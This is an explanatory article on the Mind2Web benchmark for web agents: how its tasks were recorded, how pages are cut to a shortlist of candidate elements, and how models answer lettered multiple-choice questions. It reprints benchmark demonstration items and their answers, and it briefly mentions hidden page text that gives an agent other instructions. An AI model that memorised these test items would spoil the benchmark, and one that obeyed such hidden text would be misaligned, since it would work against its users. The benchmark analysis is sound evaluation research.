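# How language-model web agents are tested on choosing the next action from a page's HTML

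## The task and the recorded websites behind it

To rent a car online, a person opens a rental company's website, types a city into the pick-up field, chooses a branch from the suggestions, sets two dates on a calendar and clicks through to the available cars. A web agent is a program that carries out tasks like this from a written request. In many web agents, a language model, which is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, chooses what to do on each page. One way to test such a model is to split the task into single decisions and check them one at a time. The model receives the goal, one web page and a list of the actions so far, and must pick one item on the page and choose whether to click it, type into it or select an option from it.

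Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) gave this test its usual form in *MIND2WEB*. They recorded people carrying out tasks on real websites and published the recordings as a dataset, Mind2Web. They also introduced MindAct, a procedure that presents each recorded decision to a model as multiple-choice questions. Later tests reuse or modify the dataset, the procedure, or both.

In one of the worked examples in the prompts, the goal is to find a rental minivan in Brooklyn from April 5 to April 8 for a renter aged 22. The model gets a stretch of code from the website of Enterprise, a rental company, instead of a browser window. The code includes a menu about buying cars and an advertisement about tax refunds. The model also gets a list of the two past actions, which are typing "Brooklyn" into the search box for the pick-up location and clicking "Brooklyn, NY, US" among the suggestions. The correct next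 action is to click a button that shows the current pick-up date, March 19. Later steps, each with its own page and question, cover choosing April 5.

### Elements, steps and snapshots

HTML is the code in which a website sends a page to the browser. It describes the page as a set of elements, such as buttons, links, text fields and menus, along with many containers that only group other elements. An element begins with a tag, which gives the element's type in angle brackets. The tag may also contain attributes, each with a name and a value, and the element may contain text or other elements. The three lines below describe one tab above a search form. They are shortened from a United Airlines page in the Mind2Web viewer on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models.

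```
<li role="tab" aria_label="Search and reserve a car">
  <span> <text>Car</text> </span>
</li>
```

The `li` tag marks a list item. Its first attribute identifies the item as a tab, and its second holds a description for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. The item contains a `span`, a container with no meaning of its own, and the `span` contains the word "Car", which is probably all that a sighted visitor notices. The browser keeps this nesting in memory as the DOM (Document Object Model) tree, in which each element is a child of the one that contains it. The car tab is a child of a list, and its siblings are the tabs for flights, hotels and vacations.

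A model that works from HTML receives the tree as text, much like the three lines above. It has no picture of the page, so it has to rely on tags, attributes and nesting instead of position, colour and size. Researchers use the term "grounding" for matching an intention, such as "set the pick-up date", to one particular element in the HTML.

A step is one decision within a task, and its recorded answer consists of a target element and an operation on it. The operation is CLICK, TYPE or SELECT. TYPE and SELECT also need a value, such as the text to enter or the menu option to choose. Hovering over an element and pressing Enter both count as CLICK. In one recording on Hugging Face, of a truck rental on Budget's website, the user starts by clicking the "Reservations" button and the "Budget Truck" link, then types the zip code 08817 into a location field and clicks a date field. Mind2Web tasks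 average 7.3 steps.

The model receives the earlier steps of a task as an action history, a few lines of text that give each element's kind and label and what the user did to it. Deng and colleagues test every step separately, always with the correct history from the recording. If a model chooses the wrong city at one step, the history for the next step still shows "Brooklyn" entered, so errors do not accumulate as they would in a real session.

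The page also comes from the recording. It is a snapshot, a copy of the page just before the person acted. In this offline evaluation, the model's answer doesn't change the snapshot, and the next question shows the page the person reached. In live evaluation, which leaderboards such as Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* cover, an agent acts on working websites and has to deal with the results of its actions.

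### How workers made the recordings

Deng and colleagues divided five broad areas (Travel, Shopping, Service, Entertainment and Information) into 31 domains. For each domain they picked three to five of the most popular websites in the United States, for a total of 137. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Applicants needed at least 1,000 approved jobs and an approval rate above 98%, and had to pass a qualification test with trial recordings.

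A worker first chose a website and proposed up to five tasks for it. The worker saw ten sample tasks for inspiration, drawn at random from fifty that ChatGPT had written for that site. One sample for the American Airlines website was to rent a car in Honolulu for a week, with room for four passengers and satellite navigation. Workers were not allowed to copy the samples, and the researchers rejected proposals that were too similar to the samples or to tasks they already had. They stopped offering a website once it had about 20 tasks.

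The proposed tasks had to be goals that take several actions, not step-by-step instructions. Deng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather site. A model told to type New York into the location field, click the search button and choose tomorrow's tab only has to find three elements, but a model asked for tomorrow's weather in New York also has to work out the steps. Several earlier datasets had used step-by-step instructions.

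To record a task, the worker used two windows side by side, one with the website and one with a control panel. The recording tool ran on Playwright, a software library for controlling browsers. Before recording anything, the worker practised the task on the site, then went back to the homepage and reset whatever had changed. Recording then went step by step:

1. The worker clicked an element in the browser window. The tool highlighted it and blocked the click.
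2. In the control panel the worker chose an operation, and for typing also supplied the text. Choosing to click on a drop-down menu brought up a list of its options, and the tool stored the choice as SELECT.
3. The tool carried out the operation in the browser, and the page changed accordingly.

This is slower than ordinary browsing, but it ties each action to exactly one element and leaves out stray clicks. It also means that the recorded route is rehearsed, so Mind2Web has few recordings in which someone opens the wrong menu and backs out, as a first-time visitor might.

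The researchers checked all 2,411 recordings themselves and discarded 61, which left 2,350 tasks. They removed superfluous steps from 187 of these and reworded the descriptions of 390, about one in six, to fit the recorded actions. The description has to point to the recorded answer, because no model could be expected to tick a filter that the worker ticked but the request never mentioned. But a description reworded afterwards is likely to be more complete than the requests people type in everyday use, so the test gives little evidence of how a model handles a vague request.

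For each task, the researchers saved a self-contained copy of each page with its HTML, a copy of the DOM tree with layout and style information, a log of the network traffic and a full trace of the session. These files total roughly 300 gigabytes. A lighter release by the OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team behind Mind2Web, keeps what the text-only test needs: the page's HTML before each action, in raw and cleaned form; the operation with its value; the correct elements; and the other elements on the page. The group distributes the test tasks separately, behind a password, to reduce the chance that they end up in the training text of later models.

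Saved pages do not change, so every model can still be tested on the same tasks. *NaviQAte* (2024), a paper on a web agent of that name, points out that some of the original tasks can no longer be carried out on the live websites. However, the saved pages cover only the route that the worker took. If the worker chose the city first, there is no saved page for an agent that chooses the dates first, even if the site allows that order.

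### Bookings, pop-ups and other omissions

Many tasks on commercial websites end in an action with real effects, such as making an appointment or a reservation. To keep hired workers from filling up the calendars of real businesses, the researchers added an operation called "Click (Fake)" to the control panel. When a worker chose it for a final "Book" button, the tool recorded a click without carrying it out. The step looks like any other click in the dataset. This matters little for the test, since the model only has to name the next action, but the recordings don't show what a site does after the booking, such as displaying a confirmation page or an error message about the card.

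Deng and colleagues suggest that an agent that predicts "Click (Fake)" could ask its user for confirmation before going ahead. The idea is sensible, but the released data do not readily support it. The fields that the OSU NLP Group lists for each step distinguish CLICK, TYPE and SELECT, and the original operations also include hovering and pressing Enter. No separate label marks a click that spends money or commits the user to something. A model trained on these records therefore has no marked examples to learn the distinction from, and a model under test gets the same credit for pressing "Book" as for opening a menu.

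Pop-ups and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep automated programs out, are largely missing from Mind2Web too. The researchers chose only websites where their recording tool worked without problems. Workers closed pop-up windows and solved any CAPTCHAs during the practice round so that these would not come back during the recording, and the researchers later deleted remaining steps that had nothing to do with the task, such as closing an advertisement. Removing these interruptions avoids a scoring problem. When a cookie banner covers half the page, closing it first and ignoring it can both be reasonable, but an answer key with one correct action would count one of them as wrong. The researchers acknowledge that such interruptions are a significant part of the real web, but a model can do well on Mind2Web without having to get past one.

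Deng and colleagues mention two further limits. The sites are mostly in English and serve mainly American users, and the workers, who had a thousand approved online jobs, are presumably more at ease with websites than most people.

### Earlier tests with smaller pages

Even after these omissions, a Mind2Web page has 1,135 elements on average, far more than pages in the best-known earlier tests. MiniWoB++ consists of 100 simplified websites in the style of phone screens, with an average of 28 elements per page and 3.6 actions per task. WebShop is a single simulated shop with 12,000 products and 38 elements per page.

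Mind2Web combined large, real web pages with enough tasks to train a model and still have many left for testing. RUSS, an earlier dataset for automating web support tasks, had pages of similar size, with 801 elements per page across 22 real websites, but only 80 tasks. Task length does not distinguish Mind2Web, since WebShop tasks take 11.3 actions on average. In 2023, a page with a thousand or more elements was often too long or too expensive to give to a large language model whole, so MindAct first has a small model, the ranker, shortlist elements.

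A simulated shop responds to whatever an agent does, so researchers can let the agent explore freely and check at the end whether it bought the right thing. They lost this option when they moved from simulations to snapshots of real shops, which don't respond to an agent's actions.

### Three ways of being new

A model trained on recordings from a website may simply memorize where its buttons are. To test for a more general skill, Deng and colleagues set aside three groups of test tasks, or splits, which differ in how much is new to a model trained on the remaining 1,009 tasks. The cross-task split has new tasks on websites that appear in training. The cross-website split has new websites from areas that appear in training. The cross-domain split covers everything under Information and Service, so neither its websites nor their areas appear in training.

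The number of test tasks depends on the version of the dataset. *Multimodal-Mind2Web*, hosted on Hugging Face, pairs each saved page with a screenshot and has about a quarter fewer test tasks than the original Mind2Web. For the test splits, people checked that each page had rendered properly and that the target element was visible.

| Split | New to the model | Tasks, original | Tasks, with screenshots | Steps, with screenshots |
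|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | – | 1,009 | 1,009 | 7,775 |
| Cross-task | Task | 252 | 177 | 1,339 |
| Cross-website | Task and website | 177 | 142 | 1,019 |
| Cross-domain | Task, website and domain | 912 | 694 | 4,060 |

The cross-domain and cross-task splits differ in task length as well as in how unfamiliar their websites are. In the version with screenshots, cross-domain tasks average 5.9 steps and cross-task ones 7.6. Shorter tasks offer fewer chances to fail, which affects any measure that requires every step of a task to be right.

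Car rental is a type of travel task, and travel websites are included in the training data. *NaviQAte* gives category labels for 104 test tasks from Mind2Web-Live, a subset of Mind2Web without outdated or time-sensitive tasks. It lists car rental under Travel, alongside airlines, hotels, restaurants, ground transport and other travel. The cross-domain split should therefore contain no tasks from car-rental websites. It could still include a request for a car on another kind of website, but a cross-domain score is at best indirect evidence about renting cars. Direct evidence has to come from the other two splits, which both test a model that has already trained on travel websites.

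Published counts of the websites in each split disagree. Deng and colleagues give 73 for training, another 73 for the cross-domain split and "10 websites from each remaining top-level domain" for the cross-website split, but the two 73s alone add up to more than the total of 137. *AdaptAgent* (2024), a paper from JPMorgan's AI research group on teaching web agents by demonstration, gives 53 cross-domain websites and 10 cross-website ones. With the 73 training websites, that makes 136, which is close enough to suggest that the second 73 is a mistake. The task counts support this, since these figures give an average of about 17 tasks per website in each split. If *AdaptAgent*'s figures are right, the cross-website split has only ten websites, and one or two oddly built ones could shift its scores noticeably.

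*AdaptAgent* also raises a more serious problem, which is that some tasks in the cross-task split closely resemble training tasks. For example, one training task is to find the cheapest flight from London to New York on a date in May, and one test task is to find the cheapest flight from New York to Toronto on a date in April. The researchers measured this overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two task descriptions share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The two flight tasks share 8 words out of 16, a similarity of 0.5, and the words that differ are nearly all places and dates. If both tasks come from the same website, a model trained on the first has already seen most of the steps for the second.

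They pooled each website's training and cross-task tasks and chose the tasks least similar to any other on the site as test tasks, keeping both sets at their original size. Most published cross-task scores predate this new split or don't use it. Those scores are probably inflated for models trained on the Mind2Web recordings, but not for other models, which gain nothing from the overlap between training and test tasks.

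## How a page is cut down to a shortlist of elements

In *Dual-View Visual Contextualization for Web Navigation* (2024), Kil, Song and colleagues report that an average Mind2Web page contains 44,402 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. MindAct shortens the page in three stages before the larger model receives any of it. Simple rules first remove elements that are invisible or carry no information. The ranker then picks the 50 most promising elements from the rest, and a pruning step cuts the original page down to a small piece containing them. If one stage removes the target element, later stages cannot recover it.

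### Rules for invisible and empty elements

The rules keep only elements that are visible and meaningful, based on their attributes, their text and the elements around them. This reduces the average page from 1,135 elements to 580.

This filtering also removes some elements that people needed. Deng and colleagues report that it keeps 94.7% of the target elements in the training data, so the correct element is missing from roughly one step in nineteen before any model is involved. A button that shows only an icon can be obvious on the screen, but it is likely to be removed if its HTML has no text or informative attributes.

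### How the ranker scores an element

The ranker is DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model with 86 million parameters. Deng and colleagues chose a small model because it has to run several hundred times per page. It works as a cross-encoder, reading the request and one element together and returning a single score. The usual alternative, a dual encoder, turns the request and each element into separate lists of numbers and compares those. This is faster, but the model can't compare the two texts word by word.

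The first part of the input is the goal followed by the earlier actions. The second part describes the element by its tag, text and most informative attribute values, and gives the same details for its parent and children. In the minivan example, the first part is the request for a rental in Brooklyn plus the two actions that set the location. For the pick-up date button, the second part would include the tag `button`, the description "selected pick-up date 03/19/2023" and the number 19 from inside the button.

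If q stands for the goal and history, e for the element and f for the trained model, the calculation is:

```
score:        s = f(q, e)
probability:  p = 1 / (1 + exp(-s))
loss:         L = -[ y * log(p) + (1 - y) * log(1 - p) ]
```

The second line, the sigmoid function, converts any score to a probability between 0 and 1. The third is the binary cross-entropy loss, which training minimizes. The label y is 1 for a correct element and 0 for a wrong one. For example, a score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the element is correct and 2.13 if it is wrong, in which case training adjusts the model to score such elements lower.

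The ranker's training examples are the recorded target and any acceptable equivalents, which count as correct, and a random sample of other elements from the same page, which count as wrong. Deng and colleagues don't say how many wrong examples they drew for each correct one. Random sampling probably yields mostly easy cases, such as footer links, and few hard ones, such as the return date field when the target is the pick-up date field next to it. That would fit the results, because the ranker is much better at discarding elements than at choosing one. When Deng and colleagues used its top choice as the answer, it was right on 26.8% of cross-task steps, 21.6% of cross-website steps and 24.5% of cross-domain steps.

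At test time, the ranker scores every element left on the page, and MindAct keeps the 50 highest-scoring elements as candidates.

### From fifty candidates to a piece of the page

Fifty elements would be hard to interpret without their surroundings, so the last stage prunes the DOM tree, keeping only the candidates, all the elements that contain them, the elements inside them down to a certain depth, and some of their siblings. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) reused this procedure in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, with limits of five levels down, 50 children per element and three siblings on either side. When their version deletes a container, it moves the contents up to the next surviving container, so the tree stays connected.

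In the resulting snippet, only the candidates offered as choices have an id number. In the minivan prompt, these include a block about buying cars, a link to the company's fleet management business and the pick-up date button. The first two contain words related to cars, and a list of 50 has room for many such elements, even ones that may seem odd for a rental request. The larger model can read the other elements in the snippet but can't choose them.

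### Why Recall@50 limits every later score

Recall@50 is the share of all steps with an acceptable element among the top 50. Deng and colleagues measured 88.9% on the cross-task split, 85.3% on the cross-website split and 85.7% on the cross-domain split. On the other 11–15% of steps, the larger model has no correct option. Apart from small differences in averaging, these figures therefore limit both element accuracy and the step success rate, which also requires the right operation. If the figures leave out steps whose target the cleaning rules had already removed, the true limit is lower, around 84% for the cross-task split (0.947 × 0.889).

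Suppose the pick-up date button ranks 51st. The goal mentions April 5 and April 8 while the button shows March 19, so 50 other elements could easily score higher, among them the location field, the city suggestions, a menu for the renter's age and several links about vans. MindAct keeps only the top 50, so it drops the button. The button may still appear in the snippet as the sibling of a candidate, and the larger model may well work out from the words "pick-up date" that this is the element to click. But the model can't select it, because the button has no id and no letter among the answers. The best available reply is None to every question, and the step still counts as a failure.

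The shortlist rules out a correct answer only if it omits every element that would count as correct. The button contains a `span` with the number 19, and clicking the `span` has the same effect as clicking the button. If the `span` had made the top 50, the model could have picked it and the answer would have counted.

The limit on whole tasks is much lower, because one missing target is enough to fail a task. If misses were independent, the probability that a seven-step task had all its targets on the shortlists would be 0.889^7, or about 44%. Misses probably cluster on awkwardly built websites, which would make the actual figure higher, but even a model that always chose correctly from the shortlists would fail many tasks.

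How much the limit matters depends on the model choosing the element. Kil and colleagues tested shortlists of different lengths on the cross-task split, using Flan-T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model, to choose from them.

| Candidates kept | Recall | Element accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 61.0% | 39.2% |
| 10 | 73.5% | 41.4% |
| 50 | 88.9% | 42.0% |

With a single candidate, almost every error comes from the ranker. The target is usually on the list when there are 50 candidates, but the model still misses it in more than half of the steps where it is listed. Going from 10 candidates to 50 raised the highest possible accuracy by 15 percentage points, but actual accuracy rose by less than one point. A model that always recognised the right element would have gained all 15 points, so the ranker accounts for a growing share of the errors as models improve.

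Shortlist length also affects comparisons between models. To save money, Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the top 10 candidates, and the fine-tuned models the top 50. GPT-4's ceiling on the cross-task split was therefore probably close to 74%, against 89% for the others. The original ranker can also limit scores in later tests. Inspect Evals, a public collection of model tests hosted by the UK AI Security Institute, includes a version of the test by Deng and colleagues that downloads the original ranker's stored scores instead of running a new one. Results are easier to compare because every model gets the same shortlists, but a 2026 model fails wherever the 2023 ranker missed the target.

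### Labels, layout and identical buttons

Recall@50 counts only whether the target survives. A target can be on the shortlist without the information that would identify it.

One problem is that an element and its label can be next to each other on the screen but far apart in the HTML, because developers are free to arrange the code differently from the page. A menu for choosing a number of passengers may sit beside the words "Number of Passengers", but the ranker gets only the element's parent and children as context, so it may get the menu without those words. Kil and colleagues give an example from a truck rental with pick-up at 11 am. The correct element is a menu described only as a "combobox", though the button beside it on the screen reads "Pick-up Mar22". MindAct clicked a button labelled "Vehicles" instead. Later in the same task, it had to tick "4+" under the number of passengers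 but chose a button called "Extra 4".

Identical buttons are even harder to rank. The truck page has two "Select" buttons, one for each of two trucks at different prices, and the task is to choose the cheaper truck. If the buttons' parents and children also look alike, the ranker receives the same text for both and must give them the same score. Only the price printed nearby distinguishes them. The snippet may include that price if it is among the few siblings that the pruning step keeps. Otherwise, the larger model can't tell which button is correct. Some duplicate buttons also cause problems for the answer key.

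Enomoto and colleagues tested the effect of losing context more directly. They took steps from successful runs by language-model agents, removed parts of the page, and looked for a minimal set of items whose removal made the agent fail. This set usually contained a single item, which was not always part of the target. In one case, an agent that had to choose an option from a menu failed when the researchers deleted the `class` attribute of a different menu. This attribute normally controls styling, and cleaning rules often remove it. A measure that considers only the target, such as Recall@50, would not detect this loss.

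### Neighbours from the screenshot

Kil and colleagues tried to restore the missing labels with a method called Dual-VCR. For each element, it finds the five others whose centres are closest on the rendered page and adds their text to the ranker's input. It also adds visual features of the element and its neighbours, which a separate image model extracts from the screenshot. The larger model also receives the neighbours' text with each of its options.

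Adding the neighbours' text alone raised the share of steps on which the ranker put a correct element first from 25.4% to 37.3%. Adding only the element's own visual features raised it to 37.1%, and the full combination reached 38.4%, so the two kinds of information seem to overlap heavily. The neighbours' text helped more with the final choice of element. With MindAct's original method of choosing, element accuracy on the cross-task split rose from 42.0% to 44.6% when the ranker used the neighbours' text, but only to 42.5% when it used visual features alone. Replacing the neighbours with five random elements made the ranker worse than using no neighbours at all, so extra text by itself doesn't explain the gain from neighbours.

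Dual-VCR raised recall@50, which sets the upper limit on element accuracy, only slightly, from 88.9% to 90.1%. With Flan-T5-base choosing the element, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 47.0% on the cross-task split, but only from 30.7% to 32.7% on the cross-website split and from 31.5% to 33.2% on the cross-domain split. The added context seems to help most on websites that were in the model's training data.

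### Summaries with look-up

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts*, did without a trained ranker. Their system, ReadAgent, has a large language model read long texts in summary and go back to the original where necessary. For web pages it works as follows:

1. A program cuts the DOM tree at a fixed depth, between five and seven levels down, so that each piece contains one element and everything inside it.
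2. The model summarises each piece, and the numbered summaries together form an outline of the page.
3. Given the goal, the action history and the outline, the model names the pieces it wants to see in full.
4. The model reads the original HTML of those pieces and names the element, the operation and any value.

In the minivan example, the summary of one piece might read "search form with location, dates and renter's age". That would be enough for the model to open the piece, even though the date button shows the wrong month. But a summary can also leave out the needed element. If this one mentioned only the location field, the model would have no cue to open the piece and could not choose the date button, just as when the button ranked 51st.

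Lee and colleagues call the performance on Mind2Web promising. Their tests on stories show more clearly what the look-up contributes. GPT-3.5 answered 66.1% of questions correctly from the summaries alone, 72.1% when it could reopen up to six pages of the story, and 73.3% from the full text. Reopening pages thus recovered most of the accuracy lost by summarizing, although stories contain nothing like a button, whose exact code matters. The method also calls a large model many times for every new web page, whereas MindAct's ranker needs only a small model.

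### Programs that prune the page

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prune4Web*, use the language model to decide what to look for and leave the search to an ordinary program. A planner looks at a screenshot and writes a sub-task, such as "find the destination field". A second model turns the sub-task into keywords with weights. A fixed scoring program then checks every interactive element for these keywords and keeps the top 20. Each match adds the following to an element's score:

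```
keyword weight × quality of the match × importance of the attribute
```

Zhang and colleagues rank exact matches above partial ones and visible text above hidden attributes. Enomoto and colleagues, who rebuilt the program, assign a match quality of 0.8 when the keyword appears inside a longer text, and an importance of 0.8 when that text is a screen-reader label. If the sub-task is to open the pick-up date and the model gives the keyword "pick-up date" a weight of 40, a date button whose label contains those words scores 40 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 25.6 points. The March date on the button doesn't affect this score, because the planner has already translated the goal into the name of a field.

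When the models were given the correct sub-task, which GPT-4o had written for the recorded data, the correct element was among the top 20 on more than 97% of steps, and pruning raised the share of steps with the right final choice from 46.8% to 88.3%. The 97% is not comparable with MindAct's 88.9%, because a model told to open the pick-up date no longer has to work out what to do next, which is much of what the test measures. When the system had to write its own sub-tasks, its step success rate was 52.4% on the cross-task split (52.0% for the best MindAct model), 44.9% on the cross-website split (38.9%) and 46.1% on the cross-domain split (39.6%). It therefore made clear gains only on unfamiliar websites. These gains are approximate, because Zhang and colleagues tested on the version of the dataset with screenshots, while the MindAct figures match those published for the original.

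In *Beyond Pixels*, Schiepanski and Piël (2025) avoid ranking elements. Their program, D2Snap, shrinks the page the way software shrinks a photograph, without using the agent's goal. It merges nested containers, drops attributes that rarely matter and shortens long passages of text, but it never removes an element that a user can act on, so a date button can't be lost for ranking too low.

The shrinking method was tested with GPT-4o on 52 page snapshots from 18 tasks. Before shrinking, 42% of the pages exceeded the model's limit of 128,000 tokens. Afterwards, all of them fit, and the average page used 16.5% of the limit. GPT-4o identified the right elements on 73% of the shrunken pages, compared with 67% when it worked from screenshots with numbered labels. With so few pages, that difference could easily be due to chance. The scoring was also more lenient than Mind2Web's, because the model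 could name several elements and still succeed if it included the necessary ones.

Schiepanski and Piël started with a mild reduction setting that gave 71% success, then increased one kind of reduction at a time. Merging most of the containers made the pages 18% smaller, and success was 73%. Dropping most attributes made them 53% smaller, and success fell to 67%. These differences in success are small, but flattening the page completely cut success to 42%. Schiepanski and Piël take this as evidence that the HTML structure carries information. They may be right, but the flattened version had also lost nearly all its attributes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing structure from that of losing attributes.

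### Whether models with long contexts still need a ranker

An average Mind2Web page of 44,000 tokens fits within a 128,000-token limit, so most of these pages no longer need a ranker to shorten them. A ranker could still help if models do better with a selection of elements than with the whole page.

Small models choose elements more accurately from a shortlist than from the full page. When Kil and colleagues gave Flan-T5-base the entire HTML, its element accuracy was 38.6%, compared with 42.0% using MindAct's shortlist, even though a shortlist can leave out the correct element. This may not hold for larger models. *FocusAgent* (2025), a paper on trimming pages with a language model, cites evidence that stronger models can gain from full HTML, especially when they can reason at greater length, while weaker ones hallucinate more as the input grows. *Read More, Think More* (April 2026) still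 described the question as insufficiently examined.

A month later, Enomoto and colleagues compared 11 ways of presenting a page, with Qwen3.5-122B, a much larger model, choosing the actions. They used two other tests. WorkArena has 33 tasks on a business platform, and WebLINX scores single recorded steps much as Mind2Web does. The full page gave the highest success rates, 48.5% on WorkArena and 14.4% on WebLINX. With methods that rank elements, success fell most when they had to cut the page to a small fraction of its length. In one failure, similar to that of the date button in 51st place, an agent had to set a date format to "dd/MM/yyyy", a string that shares no word with the goal. A ranker based on shared words missed it even when keeping 500 candidates, and one based on similarity of meaning had to keep at least 100 to include it.

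Each step on WorkArena took 66 seconds with the full page, compared with 30 seconds with a pruning program that kept about a fifth of it. The program's rules came from an automated search that rewarded keeping the necessary elements. One rule kept every menu and option regardless of its text, which preserved the date format. Success with the program was lower than with the full page, at 40.9% on WorkArena and 12.7% on WebLINX. The WorkArena drop could be due to chance, since there were only 33 tasks, but the WebLINX drop was statistically significant. Asking a large model to select the elements took more time than it saved, with the slowest method taking 210 seconds per step.

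Cost is therefore the main remaining argument for shortening pages. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (Ianta and Stroulia, 2026) describes an agent that sends the model only the regions of a page relevant to the current action. On 45 tasks in a learning platform, it used 44% fewer tokens than one earlier agent and 80% fewer than another. Part of the saving comes from tracking progress without a language model. The agent also needs recorded demonstrations of each application beforehand, so it is better suited to automating the same few systems every day than to working on unfamiliar websites. *FocusAgent* adds a security argument, since a shorter page leaves less room for hidden text meant to give the agent other instructions.

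A capable model that can take in the whole page thus has no clear need for a ranker to choose well. Where speed or cost matters, rules that keep every interactive element look safer than a fixed list of 50. The multiple-choice test still needs a shortlist, because offering several hundred elements as options would make it a different test. Anyone who wants a score comparable with the published MindAct results also has to use the same shortlists, including those without a correct answer.

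## How the choices are presented and narrowed to one answer

Once the ranker has picked 50 candidates, MindAct presents them to the larger model a few at a time in a series of questions. Each question contains part of the page, the goal, the past actions and a short list of lettered choices. Narrowing a full shortlist to one action takes at least ten questions. A model's score therefore depends on how well it handles this format as well as how well it understands web pages.

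### The question about the minivan

Deng and colleagues print the prompt for the GPT models in an appendix. It begins with a system message, a standing instruction that describes the model as a helpful assistant with a talent for website design and navigation. The question about the Brooklyn rental has five parts:

1. The HTML snippet, which starts at Enterprise's main menu.
2. The goal, with the dates and the renter's age.
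3. The two past actions.
4. A request for the next action, with an instruction to choose A if the correct action is not on the page.
5. The lettered choices.

The past actions are in shorthand. Shortened a little further, they are:

```
[searchbox] Pick-up & Return Location ... -> TYPE: Brooklyn
[option] Brooklyn, NY, US -> CLICK
```

There are four choices:

| Letter | Code | Content |
|---|---|---|
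| A | – | None of the above |
| B | `<div id=0>` | A block of the menu that begins with "Buy A Car" |
| C | `<div id=1>` | The words "Enterprise Fleet Management" |
| D | `<button id=2>` | The selected pick-up date, 03/19/2023 |

The answer is the letter D, followed on a new line by the action CLICK. If the action is TYPE or SELECT, a third line gives the value. Each choice repeats only the beginning of an element's code, but the element's id number also appears in the snippet, so the model can find the surrounding elements there.

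### Three solved examples

The minivan question is the last of three solved examples, called demonstrations, that come before the real question in every prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neither model was trained on Mind2Web, so they can learn the format only from these examples.

The first demonstration comes from Tock, a restaurant booking site. The goal is to check for a restaurant in Boston that offers pickup for one guest on March 18, and there are no past actions. The choices are a button for booking a reservation, a menu set to "Dine in" and a block of promotional text. The correct answer is to select "Pickup" from the menu.

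In the second, the goal is to compare fares for a flight from Springfield, Illinois, to Austin, Texas, on April 29. The user has already entered both airports on the United Airlines site. The choices are a tab for hotels, a block with the word "Dates" and a button for clearing dates, and a list of links to mobile tools and United's TikTok account. The correct answer is None, even though setting the date would be a sensible next step and one of the choices mentions dates. Apparently, a block that only surrounds date controls doesn't count as the right element.

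Deng and colleagues' three demonstrations give the answers without explanations. *AgentBench* (2023), a collection of tests for language-model agents, uses the same demonstrations but adds a line of reasoning before each answer. For the United page, the reasoning is that no element lets the user set the date or view the fare. For the minivan, it is that the location is already set to Brooklyn, so the pick-up date comes next. *AgentBench* also offers only the top 10 candidates, so its scores can't isolate the effect of the added reasoning.

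None is the correct answer in one demonstration out of three, but it is correct far more often in the test. If the target is in one of ten groups, None is the correct answer to the questions about the other nine groups. A model that inferred how often None is correct from the demonstrations would choose it too rarely.

The Flan-T5 models are given no demonstrations. Deng and colleagues instead fine-tuned them on questions in the same format, built from the 1,009 training tasks. Flan-T5-XL, the largest of the three, scored 10.8% on the cross-task split without this fine-tuning and 52.0% with it. Flan-T5 had already learned to answer multiple-choice questions on other subjects, and Deng and colleagues attribute its low score without fine-tuning to a lack of training on HTML and code.

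Models can also lose points by not answering in the required format. Across all its tasks, most of which are unrelated to Mind2Web, *AgentBench* classified 10.4% of outcomes from open-source models as format failures, compared with 6.0% for commercial models.

### From fifty candidates to one

MindAct narrows the shortlist in rounds, like a knockout tournament in which a whole group can go out at once:

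```
survivors = the 50 candidates, in random order
repeat
    split the survivors into groups of up to 5
    for each group, ask: which of these elements, or None?
    survivors = the elements the model chose
until there is one survivor (the answer) or none (no answer)
```

Published descriptions differ on group size. Deng and colleagues describe up to five candidates plus a None option, making up to six choices. Kil and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Mind2Web, count None as one of the five, leaving up to four candidates. *AgentBench* and *ScribeAgent* (2024), a paper on a specialised web agent, both describe five candidates, so five plus None seems more likely. The demonstrations don't settle the question because each has only three candidates.

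The first round takes ten questions with groups of five, or 13 with groups of four. With groups of five, the procedure stops after that round if the model chooses an element in only one group and None in the other nine. If two to five elements survive, one more question is needed. If six to ten survive, two more are needed, and then possibly a last one between two winners, so the maximum is 13 questions in total.

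The cross-task split has 2,094 steps, so testing one model on it takes about 21,000 to 27,000 questions. Each question to a GPT model also includes the three demonstrations. This helps explain why Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 50 tasks per split and gave it 10 candidates per step, so each step takes two or three questions.

Most of the questions are about groups without the target, and a small error rate on these adds up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the model picks the target from its own group 90% of the time, and that it picks the target 70% of the time in a final question against wrong survivors. Let r be the chance that it accepts a wrong element from a group without the target. If errors are independent and one final question is always enough, the chance of ending with the right element is:

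```
0.9 × [ (1 - r)^9 + (1 - (1 - r)^9) × 0.7 ]
```

| Wrong acceptances per group (r) | Wrong survivors, on average | Steps with no wrong survivor | Steps with the right final element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | 63% | 80% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 39% | 73% |
| 20% | 1.8 | 13% | 67% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 4% | 64% |

A model that correctly rejects 90% of the groups it should reject still lets at least one wrong element through on 61% of steps. Such mistakes are easy to make because the model compares only elements in the same group. If the return date button and the pick-up date button are in different groups, the return date button may well be the best of the five elements in its group, and the model doesn't compare the two buttons until the next round.

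However, choosing None too readily lowers the result more than accepting too many choices, because a wrong rejection of the target is final, while a wrong acceptance only leads to another question. If the model picked the target from its group 60% of the time instead of 90%, the result in the 10% row would fall from 73% to 49%.

In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misinterprets the goal will do so in every group. Having more than one acceptable element also helps somewhat. If the date button and the `span` inside it are both on the shortlist but in different groups, the model has two chances to keep a correct element.

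### Why the model chooses an element instead of writing it

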